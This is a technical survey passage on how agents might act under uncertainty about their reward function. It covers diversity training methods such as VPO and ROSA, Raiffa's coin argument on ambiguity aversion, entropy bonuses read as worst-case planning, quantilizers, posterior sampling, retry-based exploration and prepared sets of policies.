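Diversity alone doesn't explain VPO's results. On the task with several documents, training with a fixed reward produced sets with more varied scores than VPO's (0.81 against 0.59, measured by the average distance between answers' scores), but their best answers were worse. Varied answers help only if some of them are good. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained each method only once per task, so small differences such as 0.279 against 0.267 could be due to chance.

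They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, once with ordinary training and once with VPO. The ordinarily trained model did better with one attempt at each problem, but the VPO model overtook it as the number of attempts grew. They also tested each model inside a search program that repeatedly revises its best attempts, using 32 hard problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. Over 200 rounds, the VPO model kept finding new solutions, while the ordinarily trained model soon stopped improving.

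These results support training for coverage when a search will follow, but they are only indirect evidence for diversity when the reward function is unknown. The researchers knew the final weighting and varied the weights in training so that the search would have more strategies to work with. VPO may therefore have found better solutions just because it explored more.

VPO helps less when the candidates agree, as the theory of set value predicts. On a set of general prompts, the five reward components, including honesty and helpfulness, were strongly correlated. VPO's best answers on these prompts were no better than those of ordinary methods, and sometimes worse.

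It is also unclear whether writing answers in sequence is the best way to avoid repeats. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* that independent sampling did better than sequential sampling on mathematics and programming. They attribute this mainly to models exploring less once they have seen their earlier answers.

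The number of answers per sequence may matter. In machine translation, *Ladders in Chaos* (2026) reports that the second translation was identical to the first about 90 per cent of the time when the two were sampled independently, and almost never when the model could see the first. In later rounds, though, the model that could see its earlier translations repeated them more often than independent sampling did. VPO uses short sequences of three answers and starts new sequences independently to get more, which should limit both kinds of repetition.

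Writing the answers together also makes it harder to tell which deserve credit. ROSA can reward each draw for what it adds, but VPO gives every answer in a sequence the same credit. If the first two answers are A and B and the third is useless, training reinforces all three. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest crediting each answer for the weightings under which it is the best in its set. This would give jointly written sets ROSA's main advantage.

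## Whether choosing at random protects against an unknown reward function

ROSA's optimal policy is random because someone who knows the right reward function will pick the best of several draws. If the agent instead draws once and nobody picks afterwards, an agent that averages over the posterior gains nothing by choosing at random, since no mixture of actions has a higher expected reward than the best action in it. A maximin agent does seem to gain something. In the running example, C guarantees 3, while taking A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise guarantees an expected 3.75. Decision theorists have disagreed since 1961 about whether the extra 0.75 is a real gain.

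### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa introduced a coin toss to defend Savage's theory against Ellsberg's urn problem, in which many people prefer betting on an urn with a known half-and-half mix of red and black balls to betting on one with an unknown mix. *Preferences for Flexibility and Randomization under Uncertainty* (Saito, 2014) retells his reply. A bettor facing the unknown urn tosses a fair coin and bets on red if it lands heads and black if it lands tails. Whichever colour is drawn, the bettor had an even chance of having bet on it. The unknown urn therefore offers the same chance of winning as the known urn, so there is no reason to prefer the known one.

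Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, strengthen the argument slightly by putting 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn. A bet on white from that urn wins 49 per cent of the time. Choosing a colour by coin toss and betting on it in the unknown urn wins 50 per cent of the time whatever that urn contains, so the bet on white is strictly worse. In the running example, C is strictly worse than the maximin mixture in the same way, because the mixture has a higher expected reward under both candidate reward functions.

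If a maximin agent accepts this argument, its choices no longer show that it is cautious. It tosses the coin and takes A or B, and some averaging agent would have taken either of them, depending on whether it gave R1 a probability above or below 0.375. The maximin agent's caution would show only if it took C, which it never does. Kuzmics proved in 2017, using Wald's complete class theorem, that this holds in every decision problem. Someone who can randomize and then stick to the result never makes a choice that Savage's theory rules out, as long as they never pick an option that is worse in every state.

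### Before or after the toss

The coin's protection depends on whether the agent considers the worst case before or after the flip. If an adversary has to choose the reward function before the coin lands, the mixture guarantees an expected reward of 3.75. If the adversary can choose afterward, it picks R2 when the coin selects A and R1 when the coin selects B, so the agent gets 0 either way. C is then the best choice because it guarantees 3.

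Saito (2011), in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, drew this distinction for the urns. If you toss the coin after the ball's colour is settled, you have an even chance of winning whichever colour it is. If you toss it before, you are left with a bet on one colour and know no more about that colour's chances than you did at the start.

In the 2014 paper, Saito adds two objections. In Ellsberg's questions, the experimenter had already fixed the colour of the bet, so there was nothing to randomize over. Raiffa also assumed that people would follow the result of the coin toss. If the result is A, a maximin agent that reconsiders sees a worst case of 0 for A, 3 for C, and 3.75 for tossing again. It tosses again, has the same reason to do so after the next toss, and may never act.

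Saito doesn't declare either timing correct. His model includes a number δ between 0 and 1 for how far the agent believes that randomizing removes the uncertainty. The agent values a menu of options at

max over ρ of { δ × W(ρ) + (1 − δ) × Σ ρ(x) W(x) },

where ρ gives the probability of picking each option x on the menu. W(x) is the lowest expected reward of x over the agent's set of priors, and W(ρ) is the lowest expected reward of the mixture as a whole. In the running example, with every prior allowed, the maximin mixture scores 3.75δ and C scores 3. The agent therefore tosses the coin only if δ is above 0.8.

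He derives the formula from conditions on how an agent ranks menus. Most of these conditions extend those of Gilboa and Schmeidler. One new condition requires the agent to rank one menu at least as high as another if it offers a better way to randomize under both views of the coin. If the agent has more than one prior, its ranking of menus determines δ exactly. An observer can therefore learn how much the agent trusts the coin without seeing a toss, which matters because people might randomize in their heads.

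Saito also proves that, of two agents with the same set of priors, the one with the higher δ has a stronger preference both for larger menus and for randomizing. In Kreps's model, people want larger menus because they expect to learn their taste before they choose. Saito's agent learns nothing before choosing, and wants both A and B only to mix them. The pair is worth at most 3.75 to this agent, compared with a worst case of 6 if someone who knows the reward function will choose.

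Saito uses the formula to calculate what a person would pay to switch to the known urn. Suppose the chance of red could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, and a win is worth 1. Someone who has to bet on red would pay 0.2. Someone free to pick the colour would pay only 0.2 × (1 − δ), which is 0.1 for δ = 0.5 and nothing for δ = 1.

### How people treat the coin

Kuzmics and colleagues tested whether people find Raiffa's argument convincing once they have thought about it. Each participant made one choice, and some could let a coin toss decide which of the two colours in the unknown urn to bet on. A third party tossed the coin after the experimenters had drawn the balls, and the experimenters then placed the bet for the participant. Participants therefore had no reason to worry about the timing of the toss or about following its result.

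Before choosing, some participants watched one or two short videos. One video went through the ball colours and explained that flipping the coin wins half the time whichever colour is drawn. The other went through the sides of the coin and explained that the chance of winning is unknown whether it lands heads or tails.

| Videos shown | Bet on white, no coin offered | Bet on white, coin offered | Chose the coin |
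|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 37% | 26% |
| By ball colour | 27% | 29% | 67% |
| By side of the coin | not tested | 41% | 41% |
| Both | 58% | 23% | 55% |

People's ratings of the coin evidently depend on which explanation they have just heard. After both videos, most people took the coin when the experimenters offered it, and most bet on white when it wasn't offered. Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people find caution about unknown odds reasonable but can't randomize on their own and commit to it. However, the groups had only 44 to 60 members, and the researchers decided only after seeing the data to compare the two conditions.

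In *Randomize at Your Own Risk*, Baillon, Halevy and Li (2022) varied the timing in an experiment with more than 400 participants. Experimenters often ask for several decisions and pay for one of them at random, which can work like Raiffa's coin. Someone who bets on each colour in the unknown bag has an even chance of winning, whatever the bag contains. When participants made a single decision, about half of them accepted a slightly smaller prize to avoid the unknown bag. When a die selected one of several decisions for payment, only 25 to 29 per cent did so consistently.

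The order of the die roll and the draw from the bag made no difference. In a follow-up study, the effect persisted even when the experimenters filled the bag after the roll, although in theory the roll doesn't help in that case. About half of the cautious participants therefore behaved as if the hedge worked regardless of timing. These results describe how people reason, but they don't establish which timing an agent should assume.

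### Which timing should an agent assume?

A user's tastes or a designer's intentions are usually settled before the agent acts, which seems to favour Raiffa's view. *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* (Ke and Zhang, 2020) allows for mixed cases, in which nature settles part of the uncertainty before the agent moves and the rest afterwards. Randomizing then removes only part of the uncertainty. If a user has only partly decided what they want when they make a request, randomizing may protect the agent only against uncertainty about the part already decided.

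But the physical order doesn't settle the matter, because the adversary is imaginary. The agent learns nothing about the reward function from the coin toss, so if ignorance was a good reason to judge A by its worst case before the toss, it still is afterwards. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, build a theory on this view. In their example, heads leads to a bet on one colour and tails to a bet on the other, both at the same unknown odds, so the mixed bet is as uncertain as either bet alone. They consider both timings plausible and think the right one depends on the application.

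Kelsey, Grant and Eichberger (2015), in *Randomization and dynamic consistency*, prove that an agent whose later preferences always agree with its earlier ones is indifferent to coin tosses made beforehand. Bade (2016) shows that agents who follow through on any plan that was optimal in advance behave like Bayesians. As an alternative, she proposes an agent that follows through on its optimal plans unless they involve randomizing. So a cautious agent apparently cannot both behave differently from a Bayesian and benefit fully from randomizing.

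A machine can easily follow a random choice, because a trained policy samples an action and carries it out without reconsidering. It is harder to say what the guarantee of 3.75 is worth in a single decision, because 3.75 is an average that no single decision yields. The maximin mixture yields nothing 62.5 per cent of the time under R1 and 37.5 per cent of the time under R2. If thousands of copies of the agent acted at once under the same reward function, their average reward would be close to 3.75, but the designer could then achieve that average without randomising, by assigning A to three copies in eight and B to the others.

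The same applies to options that an agent can blend. Someone dividing money between two funds can put 37.5 per cent in one and the rest in the other, so they don't need to choose at random. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2019) prove that, for every ambiguity-averse risk measure, there is some problem in which a random decision beats every fixed one. They have in mind problems that restrict the available options, for example to yes-or-no choices.

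Randomizing protects an agent most clearly against a real opponent who knows its policy but not which action it will draw. It can also help against obstacles that no opponent chose. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained a robot to push a puck to a goal, then added a barrier. The robot almost always hit the barrier after standard training, which had taught it a single route, but often got around it when training with an entropy bonus had taught it many.

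### The worst case behind an entropy bonus

An entropy bonus looks like a plain reward for variety, but it is also a form of worst-case planning. Let π be the policy and H(π) its entropy, and let q be any other distribution over actions. The divergence D(π‖q) = E[log π(a) − log q(a)], where the expectation is over actions drawn from π, is never negative and is zero when q = π. Since E[−log q(a)] = H(π) + D(π‖q), it follows that

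E[r(a)] + H(π) = min over q of E[r(a) − log q(a)].

The left side is the usual objective with an entropy bonus. On the right side, an adversary replaces the reward r(a) with r(a) − log q(a). Its best choice is q = π, which adds the least to the rewards of the actions that the policy takes most often.

Eysenbach and Levine prove a version for whole sequences of actions. For any policy that gives every action a positive probability, the entropy objective equals the lowest total reward over a set of altered reward functions. The set depends on the policy, so the adversary can choose a reward function after seeing where the policy tends to go. The theorem as printed gives the adversary a positive budget, but the equality is exact only if the budget is zero. Eysenbach and Levine also extend the result to changes in the environment's transition probabilities, provided that training uses a more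 pessimistic reward. They find that the policy becomes robust only with fairly large bonuses.

The family of altered rewards has an odd feature. With a finite list of actions, −log q(a) is never negative, so no altered reward is below the original. The original reward isn't in the family either, unless there is only one action. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, avoid this by penalizing divergence from a reference policy π₀. With a penalty of strength c, the same step gives

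E[r(a)] − c D(π‖π₀) = min over q of E[r(a) − c log(q(a)/π₀(a))].

Setting q = π₀ gives back the original reward, and a larger c widens the family. Brekelmans and colleagues credit Husain and colleagues (2021) with establishing the correspondence for any convex penalty, whether on the policy or on its occupancies. Brekelmans and colleagues add an exact description of the family for several common penalties, and show that the adversary's choice leaves the agent indifferent between its actions at the optimal policy, much as A and B tie under the least favourable prior.

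The earlier example of training on the posterior-mean rewards used this penalty, with c = 2 and a reference policy that chooses evenly among the three options. The trained policy takes A 83 per cent of the time. The adversary lowers the reward for A by 1.8 and raises the rewards for B by 3.4 and C by 2.2, which makes all three worth 5.2. Because the adversary chooses the worst reward function in the family for this policy, the policy's expected reward is at least 5.2 under every function in the family.

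Neither R1 nor R2 is in that family, and under R2 the policy earns only 0.7. The guarantee covers a reward function r′ when the average of e^((r − r′)/c) under the reference policy is at most 1. This average is 1.2 for R1 and 11.4 for R2. Raising c to about 4.6 would include R1, but no value of c would include R2, because a covered reward function must average at least as much as the original under the reference policy. The original averages 3.9, and R2 averages 3.

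The family of reward functions depends on the trained reward, the reference policy and c. Evidence about which other reward functions are plausible can affect this family only through the trained reward. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could express its uncertainty about the reward as a penalty, but the example shows that the family given by the usual penalty can leave out reward functions the agent considers plausible. They compare their work with that of Derman and colleagues (2021), who start from a chosen set of reward functions and derive the penalty from it. That order makes more sense if there is evidence about which reward functions belong in the set.

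### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed another way to randomize, called a quantilizer, for agents whose reward function may leave out something harmful. A quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions that its designer trusts, such as a record of what people usually do. It ranks the actions by reward, keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the distribution's probability, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities.

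Suppose the trusted distribution gives A, B and C equal probability, the ranking uses the posterior mean, and q is 1/2. The top half of the distribution contains all of A's probability and half of C's, so the quantilizer takes A with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3. Its average reward is 5.7, compared with 3.9 for the trusted distribution and 7 for always taking A.

Let c(a) ≥ 0 now stand for a hidden cost that the reward function omits. Taylor's guarantee is that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. The proof takes one line. The quantilizer never gives an action more than 1/q times its trusted probability π₀(a), so

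Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) c(a),

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking a. If A has a hidden cost of 9, the trusted distribution pays 3 on average and the quantilizer pays 6, exactly twice as much. An agent that always takes A pays 9.

No policy with the same guarantee as the quantilizer earns more reward. Suppose a hidden cost averages 1 under the trusted distribution and falls entirely on one action a. The cost of that action must then be 1/π₀(a), so a policy that takes it with probability Q(a) has an expected cost of Q(a)/π₀(a). Keeping this at or below 1/q for every action requires Q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q, which is the quantilizer's cap. The best policy under this cap starts with the highest-ranked action and gives each action as much probability as allowed until no probability is left. The quantilizer does this, so it is also a worst-case planner, with hidden costs in place of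 candidate reward functions.

The guarantee depends on how safe the trusted distribution is. If people cause a certain disaster once in a thousand actions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could cause it once in ten. A larger q is safer but gives up reward, and choosing q well requires some idea of how dangerous ordinary behaviour is. The same limit applies to excellent actions, so if one has a probability of one in a million under the trusted distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 takes it at most once in ten thousand actions.

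The proof also fails if the hidden cost can be negative. Suppose the designer ranks actions by R1 but R2 is correct. The omitted cost is then 10 for A, −6 for B and 0 for C, which averages 1.3 under the trusted distribution. With q = 1/2, the quantilizer's expected cost is 6.7, far more than twice that average. Adding 6 to every cost makes them all non-negative and restores a bound, but the bound on the original cost is then 8.7, which is much weaker. The quantilizer is therefore better suited to guarding against unknown harms than to choosing between two rival goals.

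As with Raiffa's coin, the protection holds on average over the random draw. The bound covers every non-negative cost, so it holds even if someone who knows the policy chooses the hidden cost. But if they see the action before choosing, they can put the cost on that action every time.

### Three kinds of diversity

Someone who says that an agent should act diversely because its reward function is uncertain could mean a hedging mixture, a set for later choice, or varied independent draws. In the running example, these lead to different behaviour and different rewards:

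| What the agent produces | Who picks afterwards | Average reward | Expected reward under the worse candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the maximin mixture (A with probability 0.375) | Nobody | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| The set of A and B | Someone who knows the reward function | 8.8 | 6 |
| Two independent draws from ROSA's policy (A with probability 0.795) | Someone who knows the reward function | 7.37 | 2.21 |

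Randomizing among actions as a hedge makes sense only for an agent that cares about more than average reward and evaluates the random choice before the action is drawn. Entropy bonuses also hedge against changes to the reward, and quantilizers hedge against costs, but the designer's settings define which changes and costs are covered. Offering a set of actions requires neither randomness nor aversion to uncertainty, but it does require a chooser who is informed about the reward. Drawing several actions independently also requires an informed chooser, and the randomness helps only because the policy cannot coordinate the draws.

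A policy designed for one of these purposes can do badly at another. If an informed person picks from two draws of the maximin mixture, the average reward is 5.8, less than the 7 from always taking A. If the agent uses a single draw from ROSA's policy, the expected reward under R2 is only 1.2.

GX-Chen and colleagues give imperfect reward models as one reason to want diversity, since training can exploit a model's errors. But if a chatbot shows each user a single answer, their objective gives no reason to vary that answer. A designer who still wants varied answers as a hedge needs a worst-case argument, and in the running example a designer following that argument would choose A less than half as often as ROSA does.

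## How the answer changes when decisions follow one another

Suppose the agent in the running example chooses twice, and the same reward function is right both times. It learns nothing between the two rounds. Its best plan then depends on how the two rewards combine:

| Choices | Sum of the rewards | Better of the two | log(1 + sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A | 14 | 7 | 2.13 |
| A, then B | 8.8 | 8.8 | 2.26 |
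| A, then C | 10 | 7.9 | 2.26 |
| C, then C | 6 | 3 | 1.95 |

If the rewards from the two rounds are added together, each round is the same as the single decision, and the agent should take A both times. If only the better round counts, the two choices work like a set offered to an informed chooser, and the agent should take A once and B once.

In the last column, each extra unit of reward adds less value than the one before, as with income. Taking A twice gives the agent nothing if R2 is the true reward function. Replacing one A with B or C avoids that outcome and still gives 10 or 13 under R1. With only one round, the agent would take A, which scores 1.68 against 1.39 for C. It diversifies only because it can spread its choices over two rounds, and it should plan this in advance instead of tossing a coin in each round.

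Suppose the agent sees its first reward before choosing again. If it starts with A, a reward of 10 means the reward function is R1, and a reward of 0 means it is R2. The first round averages 7, and choosing the best action for the known reward function averages 8.8 in the second, for a total of 15.8. Starting with B gives 10.6. Starting with C gives 10, because C is worth 3 under either function and the agent learns nothing from it. The best plan is therefore to start with A and switch to B if the reward is 0. This plan doesn't aim for diversity, although the agent will switch three times in ten. The logarithmic agent should follow the same plan, which scores 2.71.

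The agent is equally unsure of the reward function in all these cases. Whether varying its actions helps depends on how the outcomes combine and on what the agent learns between rounds. Many agents learn very little. For example, a robot that inferred its candidate reward functions from demonstrations may never observe a reward while it works, in which case repeating the task gives it no new reason to vary its behaviour.

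### Planning with the posterior as part of the state

An agent that can learn has to weigh what an action earns against what it reveals. The standard way to do this exactly is to treat the agent's beliefs as part of its situation. A state becomes a pair (s, b), where s is the state of the environment and b is the current posterior over reward functions. With k decisions left, the best attainable average return is

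V_k(s, b) = max over a of { r̄_b(s, a) + γ E[V_{k−1}(s′, b′)] }, with V₀ = 0.

Here r̄_b(s, a) is the mean reward under b, s′ is the next state, and b′ is the agent's posterior after updating on what it observed. Without feedback about rewards, b′ always equals b, and the problem reduces to planning for the posterior-mean reward function.

Suppose the agent never sees its rewards but can use a round to ask a question, which earns nothing and reveals the true reward function. Over T rounds, the agent earns an average of 7T if it takes A every time and 8.8(T − 1) if it asks first. It should therefore take A throughout if there are four rounds (28 against 26.4) and ask first if there are five (35.2 against 35).

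The pairs (s, b) form an ordinary Markov decision process, so some deterministic plan is optimal. The agent changes its actions as its beliefs change but never needs to choose at random. If its prior is right, no other plan has a higher average return.

The difficulty is the number of possible beliefs. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are 6¹⁰ histories after ten rounds, or about 60 million. Researchers therefore mostly use simpler rules, many of which randomize.

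### Sampling a belief and acting on it

Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, dates from 1933. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, analyse it for agents that know neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities. The agent works in episodes of fixed length:

1. Draw one complete environment at random from the posterior.
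2. Find the best policy for that environment and follow it for the whole episode.
3. Update the posterior on the observed rewards and transitions, then start again.

In the running example, the agent draws R1 with probability 0.7 and takes A, or draws R2 and takes B. It never takes C, because C isn't best under either function. The variety comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which function is correct, and disappears as evidence resolves that uncertainty.

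Keeping one draw for a whole episode lets an agent stick to one plan as it explores. For example, an agent might start each episode in the middle of a corridor, with ten steps to find a reward that is ten steps away at one end or the other. It would reach an end in every episode if it drew one belief about the reward's location per episode, but only about once in 500 episodes if it drew a new belief at every step, with even odds between the two ends.

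Osband and colleagues measure performance by cumulative regret, the total reward lost over time against the best policy for the true environment. After T steps, its average over the prior is at most of the order of

τ S √(A T log(SAT)),

where τ is the length of an episode and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The bound grows little faster than √T, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero.

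The proof uses the fact that, given the evidence so far, the sampled environment has the same distribution as the true one. The best policy's unknown value in the true environment therefore has the same average as the chosen policy's value in the sampled environment, which the agent can compute. So expected regret equals the average amount by which the chosen policy's value in the sampled environment exceeds its value in the true one. Following the policy produces evidence that corrects this overestimate.

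The result holds for any prior, but only on average over environments drawn from that prior. In simulations, posterior sampling clearly outperformed UCRL2, an algorithm that plans for the most favourable environment consistent with the data.

Osband and colleagues point out that posterior sampling is neither the optimal Bayesian plan nor a direct approximation of it. Over the two rounds with feedback, it averages 5.44 in the first and 8.8 in the second, for a total of 14.24, well below the 15.8 from starting with A. It would also never ask the question in the earlier example, because asking isn't the best action under either candidate. Without feedback, it would keep earning 5.44 a round, while always taking A earns 7. Posterior sampling is a way to learn without much computation, but it has no advantage for an averaging agent that can't learn.

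### ReMax and the value of another try

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy gradient reinforcement learning via Retrying* (Nishimori, Parmas and colleagues, 2026) argues that exploration is useful only because similar situations recur. An agent that will never face a similar situation again should take the action that currently looks best, and one that already knows the rewards has nothing to explore.

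GX-Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their objective, ReMax, is the same as ROSA's best of several draws for a single decision. But the agent uses it differently, because in ReMax the M draws are imaginary. The agent finds the policy that maximizes the objective, takes one action from it, observes the reward, updates its beliefs, and repeats.

ReMax responds to how large a reward might be, as well as to its average. In one of Nishimori and colleagues' examples, the first action is worth 2 for certain. The second is worth α with probability 1/α and otherwise nothing, so its average is always 1. For M = 2, the optimal policy never takes the second action while α is at most 2, because that action's reward can't exceed the first's. The policy takes the second action 20 per cent of the time when α is 3 and 31 per cent when α is 10. A softmax policy, which is what an entropy bonus produces,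 depends only on the averages, so it takes the second action equally often whatever α is.

In the running example, ReMax with M = 2 takes A with probability 0.795, like ROSA with two draws. Over two rounds with feedback it earns about 14.7, more than posterior sampling but still less than 15.8. Exploration therefore helps only when decisions recur, but recurrence alone isn't enough reason to randomize. Here A has the highest average reward and also reveals everything, so trying B first gains nothing. ReMax uses the best of M draws as a convenient substitute for the value of future rounds, which can be calculated exactly by including the posterior in the state.

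The substitute performs well in longer problems. Nishimori and colleagues tested it on bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly in a single state. With ten actions and 1,000 rounds, its cumulative regret was similar to that of posterior sampling and of UCB, which adds a bonus to actions the agent has seldom tried. A softmax policy over the estimated average rewards had higher regret.

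*Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* (Tong, Komiyama and colleagues, 2026) shows that under the optimal policy, every action in use has the same expected improvement, which is the average amount by which it would exceed the best of the other M − 1 draws. Posterior sampling depends only on how likely each action is to be best, while ReMax also depends on by how much. If the rewards under R2 were four times as large, posterior sampling would still take A 70 per cent of the time, but ReMax with M = 2 would take it 49 per cent of the time.

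For normally distributed rewards and K actions, Tong and colleagues prove that ReMax's cumulative regret on any fixed problem grows at most like √((M − 1) K T log T). When no two actions have the same mean, the regret eventually grows only like log T, with a coefficient at most M − 1 times the lowest that any consistently good algorithm can achieve. ReMax achieves this lowest coefficient when M = 2.

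Most of the bound comes from unlucky starts. If the best action does badly in its first few trials, its expected improvement becomes tiny and the agent may ignore it for a long time. The agent recovers most slowly when the other actions are almost equally good, because each still seems to offer some improvement over the rest. In experiments, a larger M reduced the losses from such starts but didn't always reduce total regret.

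### From bandits to games

In most environments, an agent can't return to the same state and try again. Nishimori and colleagues replace the retries with a critic, a neural network that estimates the return Q(s, a) from each action. If the K actions in a state have estimated returns q₁ ≥ q₂ ≥ … ≥ q_K, the expected best of M draws is

q₁ + Σ (q_{j+1} − q_j)(1 − C_j)^M, summed over j from 1 to K − 1,

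where C_j is the probability that the policy picks one of the top j actions. Each term is the drop in value from action j to the next, times the chance that all M draws miss the top j. Since M appears only as an exponent, it doesn't have to be a whole number, and they write m for values such as 1.2.

RePPO modifies PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. It credits each action according to its expected improvement over the other draws, and uses no entropy bonus.

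On MinAtar, a set of four simplified Atari games, RePPO with m between 1.2 and 1.4 beat PPO with an entropy bonus. Higher and lower values of m did worse. On Craftax, an open-ended game that requires long-term planning, the results were closer:

| Method on Craftax | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| PPO, no bonus | 9.31% |
| PPO with an entropy bonus, best version | 11.85% |
| RePPO, m = 1.2 | 11.87% |
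| RePPO, m = 1.4 | 10.79% |

Nishimori and colleagues also tried ten Atari games reputed to require difficult exploration. RePPO did best there with m around 0.9 to 1.0, and PPO did better without its entropy bonus. They conclude that these games need relatively little exploration. An m below 1 doesn't correspond to any number of attempts, so in practice m controls how quickly the policy settles down.

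These experiments support a link between uncertainty and diversity less strongly than the bandit results do, because RePPO has no posterior and instead treats the critic's fluctuations during training as an implicit sample of uncertain values. The objective also slows learning when there is no uncertainty. If two actions are worth 0 and 1, and the policy takes the better one with probability p, the objective is 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. This is still highest at p = 1, but for m above 1 it is almost flat there, so the policy stays random for longer. Nishimori and colleagues say that the behaviour in their games looks more like added randomness than a planned search for information.

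Nishimori and Parmas (2026) study this second effect separately in *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces*, using a known reward function. Their simplest policy draws a number a from a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, and the reward is −a². With one draw, the expected reward is −μ² − σ², so training always reduces the spread. With two draws, a wider spread can bring the better one closer to zero. At μ = −1.5, a small spread raises the expected best reward by about 1.7σ, which is more than the σ² it subtracts. Training therefore first widens the policy and then narrows it as μ approaches zero.

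They prove that, for any smooth reward function, taking two or more draws favours widening a sufficiently narrow policy, provided its mean isn't at a flat point of that function. Near the optimum, updates become small because at least one draw is probably good already. The optimum has no spread, whereas an entropy bonus in the same example leaves a permanent spread of 0.5.

Nishimori and Parmas tested an algorithm based on this objective on six simulated robot tasks. Its returns were comparable to those of SAC, a standard method with an entropy bonus. More draws generally kept the policy more random, but in one task the policy trained with the most draws ended up less random than those trained with fewer. Nishimori and Parmas suspect the cause is Adam, the usual optimization method, which rescales small updates and so cancels some of the slowdown. Variety in these tasks is a temporary aid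 to finding the best policy for one known reward function, so the results don't show how an agent should act when it doesn't know which function is right.

### Offering a choice at every step

An agent that advises a person can offer several actions at each step. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, give each state s a set of suggested actions Π(s), and the user may take any of them. Their main example is a doctor choosing treatments over several stages. Two treatments may be almost equally likely to produce remission, and the doctor may know about side effects or costs that the system's reward function leaves out.

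The system must ensure that the user can't go far wrong. It calculates what happens if the user always takes the worst suggested action:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) min over a′ in Π(s′) of Q(s′, a′), summed over s′.

Finding the worst case is an ordinary planning problem. If we reverse the sign of every reward and allow only the suggested actions, the best return is the negative of the original worst-case return. The system then searches for sets of actions that offer choice while keeping the worst-case return close to the optimum.

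A system that offers its user a set of actions in each state can't choose the sets one state at a time, because small losses add up. Suppose a task has ten stages, and at each stage the best action earns 10 and an alternative earns 9.5. If the user may lose at most 2 per cent of the total, the system can offer the alternative at no more than four stages.

Milani Fard and Pineau also ran an experiment in which people navigated between web pages. People who received hints from such a policy did better than both people without hints and the computer alone, so the users evidently knew something the system didn't.

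This approach produces different sets from those an agent would offer to cover several reward functions. A has an average reward of 7 and the next best option has 3, so a system that tolerates a 10 per cent loss would offer only A. It would reject the pair A and B, which is best for an informed chooser, because a user could pick the wrong one. Milani Fard and Pineau mention a related use, offering all the actions that can't be distinguished with limited data, but leave it to future work.

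### Preparing a set of policies

An agent can also prepare whole policies in advance and pick one when it learns the reward function. A natural choice is to prepare the nondominated policies, which are each best for at least one reward function in the uncertainty set. If the set contains R1, R2 and every weighted average of them, A and B are nondominated and C is not. An agent that prepares every nondominated policy has no regret, because one of them is best for the true reward function.

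In 2010 Regan and Boutilier used such lists to compute minimax regret. The adversary's best rival policy is always nondominated, so an agent with the list can use a linear programme to find the rewards that maximise its regret against each rival. But the list can be extremely long. Ten states and five actions allow almost ten million deterministic policies, and if the uncertainty set is wide, a great many of them can be optimal for some reward function in it.

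Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward*, look for a short list instead. They assume that every reward function is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent will learn the weights before it acts. It then follows whichever prepared policy has the highest return. They build the list as follows:

1. Start with the best policy for randomly chosen weights.
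2. Find the weights for which the best policy on the list earns least.
3. Find the best policy for those weights.
4. Add it to the list if it improves on that worst case, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

In the running example, if the agent starts with policy A, the worst case is R2, so the agent adds B. The worst case is then the average that gives R1 a weight of 0.375, under which A and B are each worth 3.75. No option is worth more under that average, so the procedure stops.

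The prepared set of A and B guaranteed 6 when only R1 and R2 were possible. Allowing averages of the two lowers the guarantee to 3.75, the same as the maximin mixture's. The minimax theorem implies that when the uncertainty set contains all averages of its members, no set of policies has a better guarantee than the best single random policy. The prepared set still does better when the true function is more favorable than the worst case. Under R1, for example, it earns 10, while the mixture earns 3.75.

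Zahavy and colleagues take weights from a ball, which includes negative weights, and prove that each added policy strictly improves the worst case. The method has no diversity bonus, but it produced diverse policies because each new policy has to cover a weakness that the others share. In tests in a grid world and on simulated robots, the policies took different routes and moved in distinct ways.

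In a task with many steps, the agent can also combine its policies as it goes. With generalized policy improvement, the agent estimates the return from taking each action available in the current state and then following each prepared policy, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one policy does the right thing only in the first of two rooms, and another only in the second. Generalized policy improvement gets both rooms right, where a single policy would get only one, because in the first room the right action followed by the second policy has a higher estimated return than either policy alone. Zahavy and colleagues show that this method never does worse than the best of the prepared policies.

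In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent prepares without even a list of features. It learns a set of policies, called skills, that visit different enough states for an observer to tell from the states which skill it is using. Formally, it maximizes the mutual information between skills and states. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that these skills don't include an optimal policy for every reward function. Part of the reason is a standard result in information theory, that reaching the maximum never requires more skills than there are states. The number of policies that are each best for some reward function can be much larger.

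Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that starting from the distribution over skills minimizes regret on a new task when an adversary chooses the reward function. This result assumes a particular procedure for adapting to the new task. The skills are therefore easier to defend as preparation for further learning than as a complete set of behaviors to choose from.

### Dividing a population

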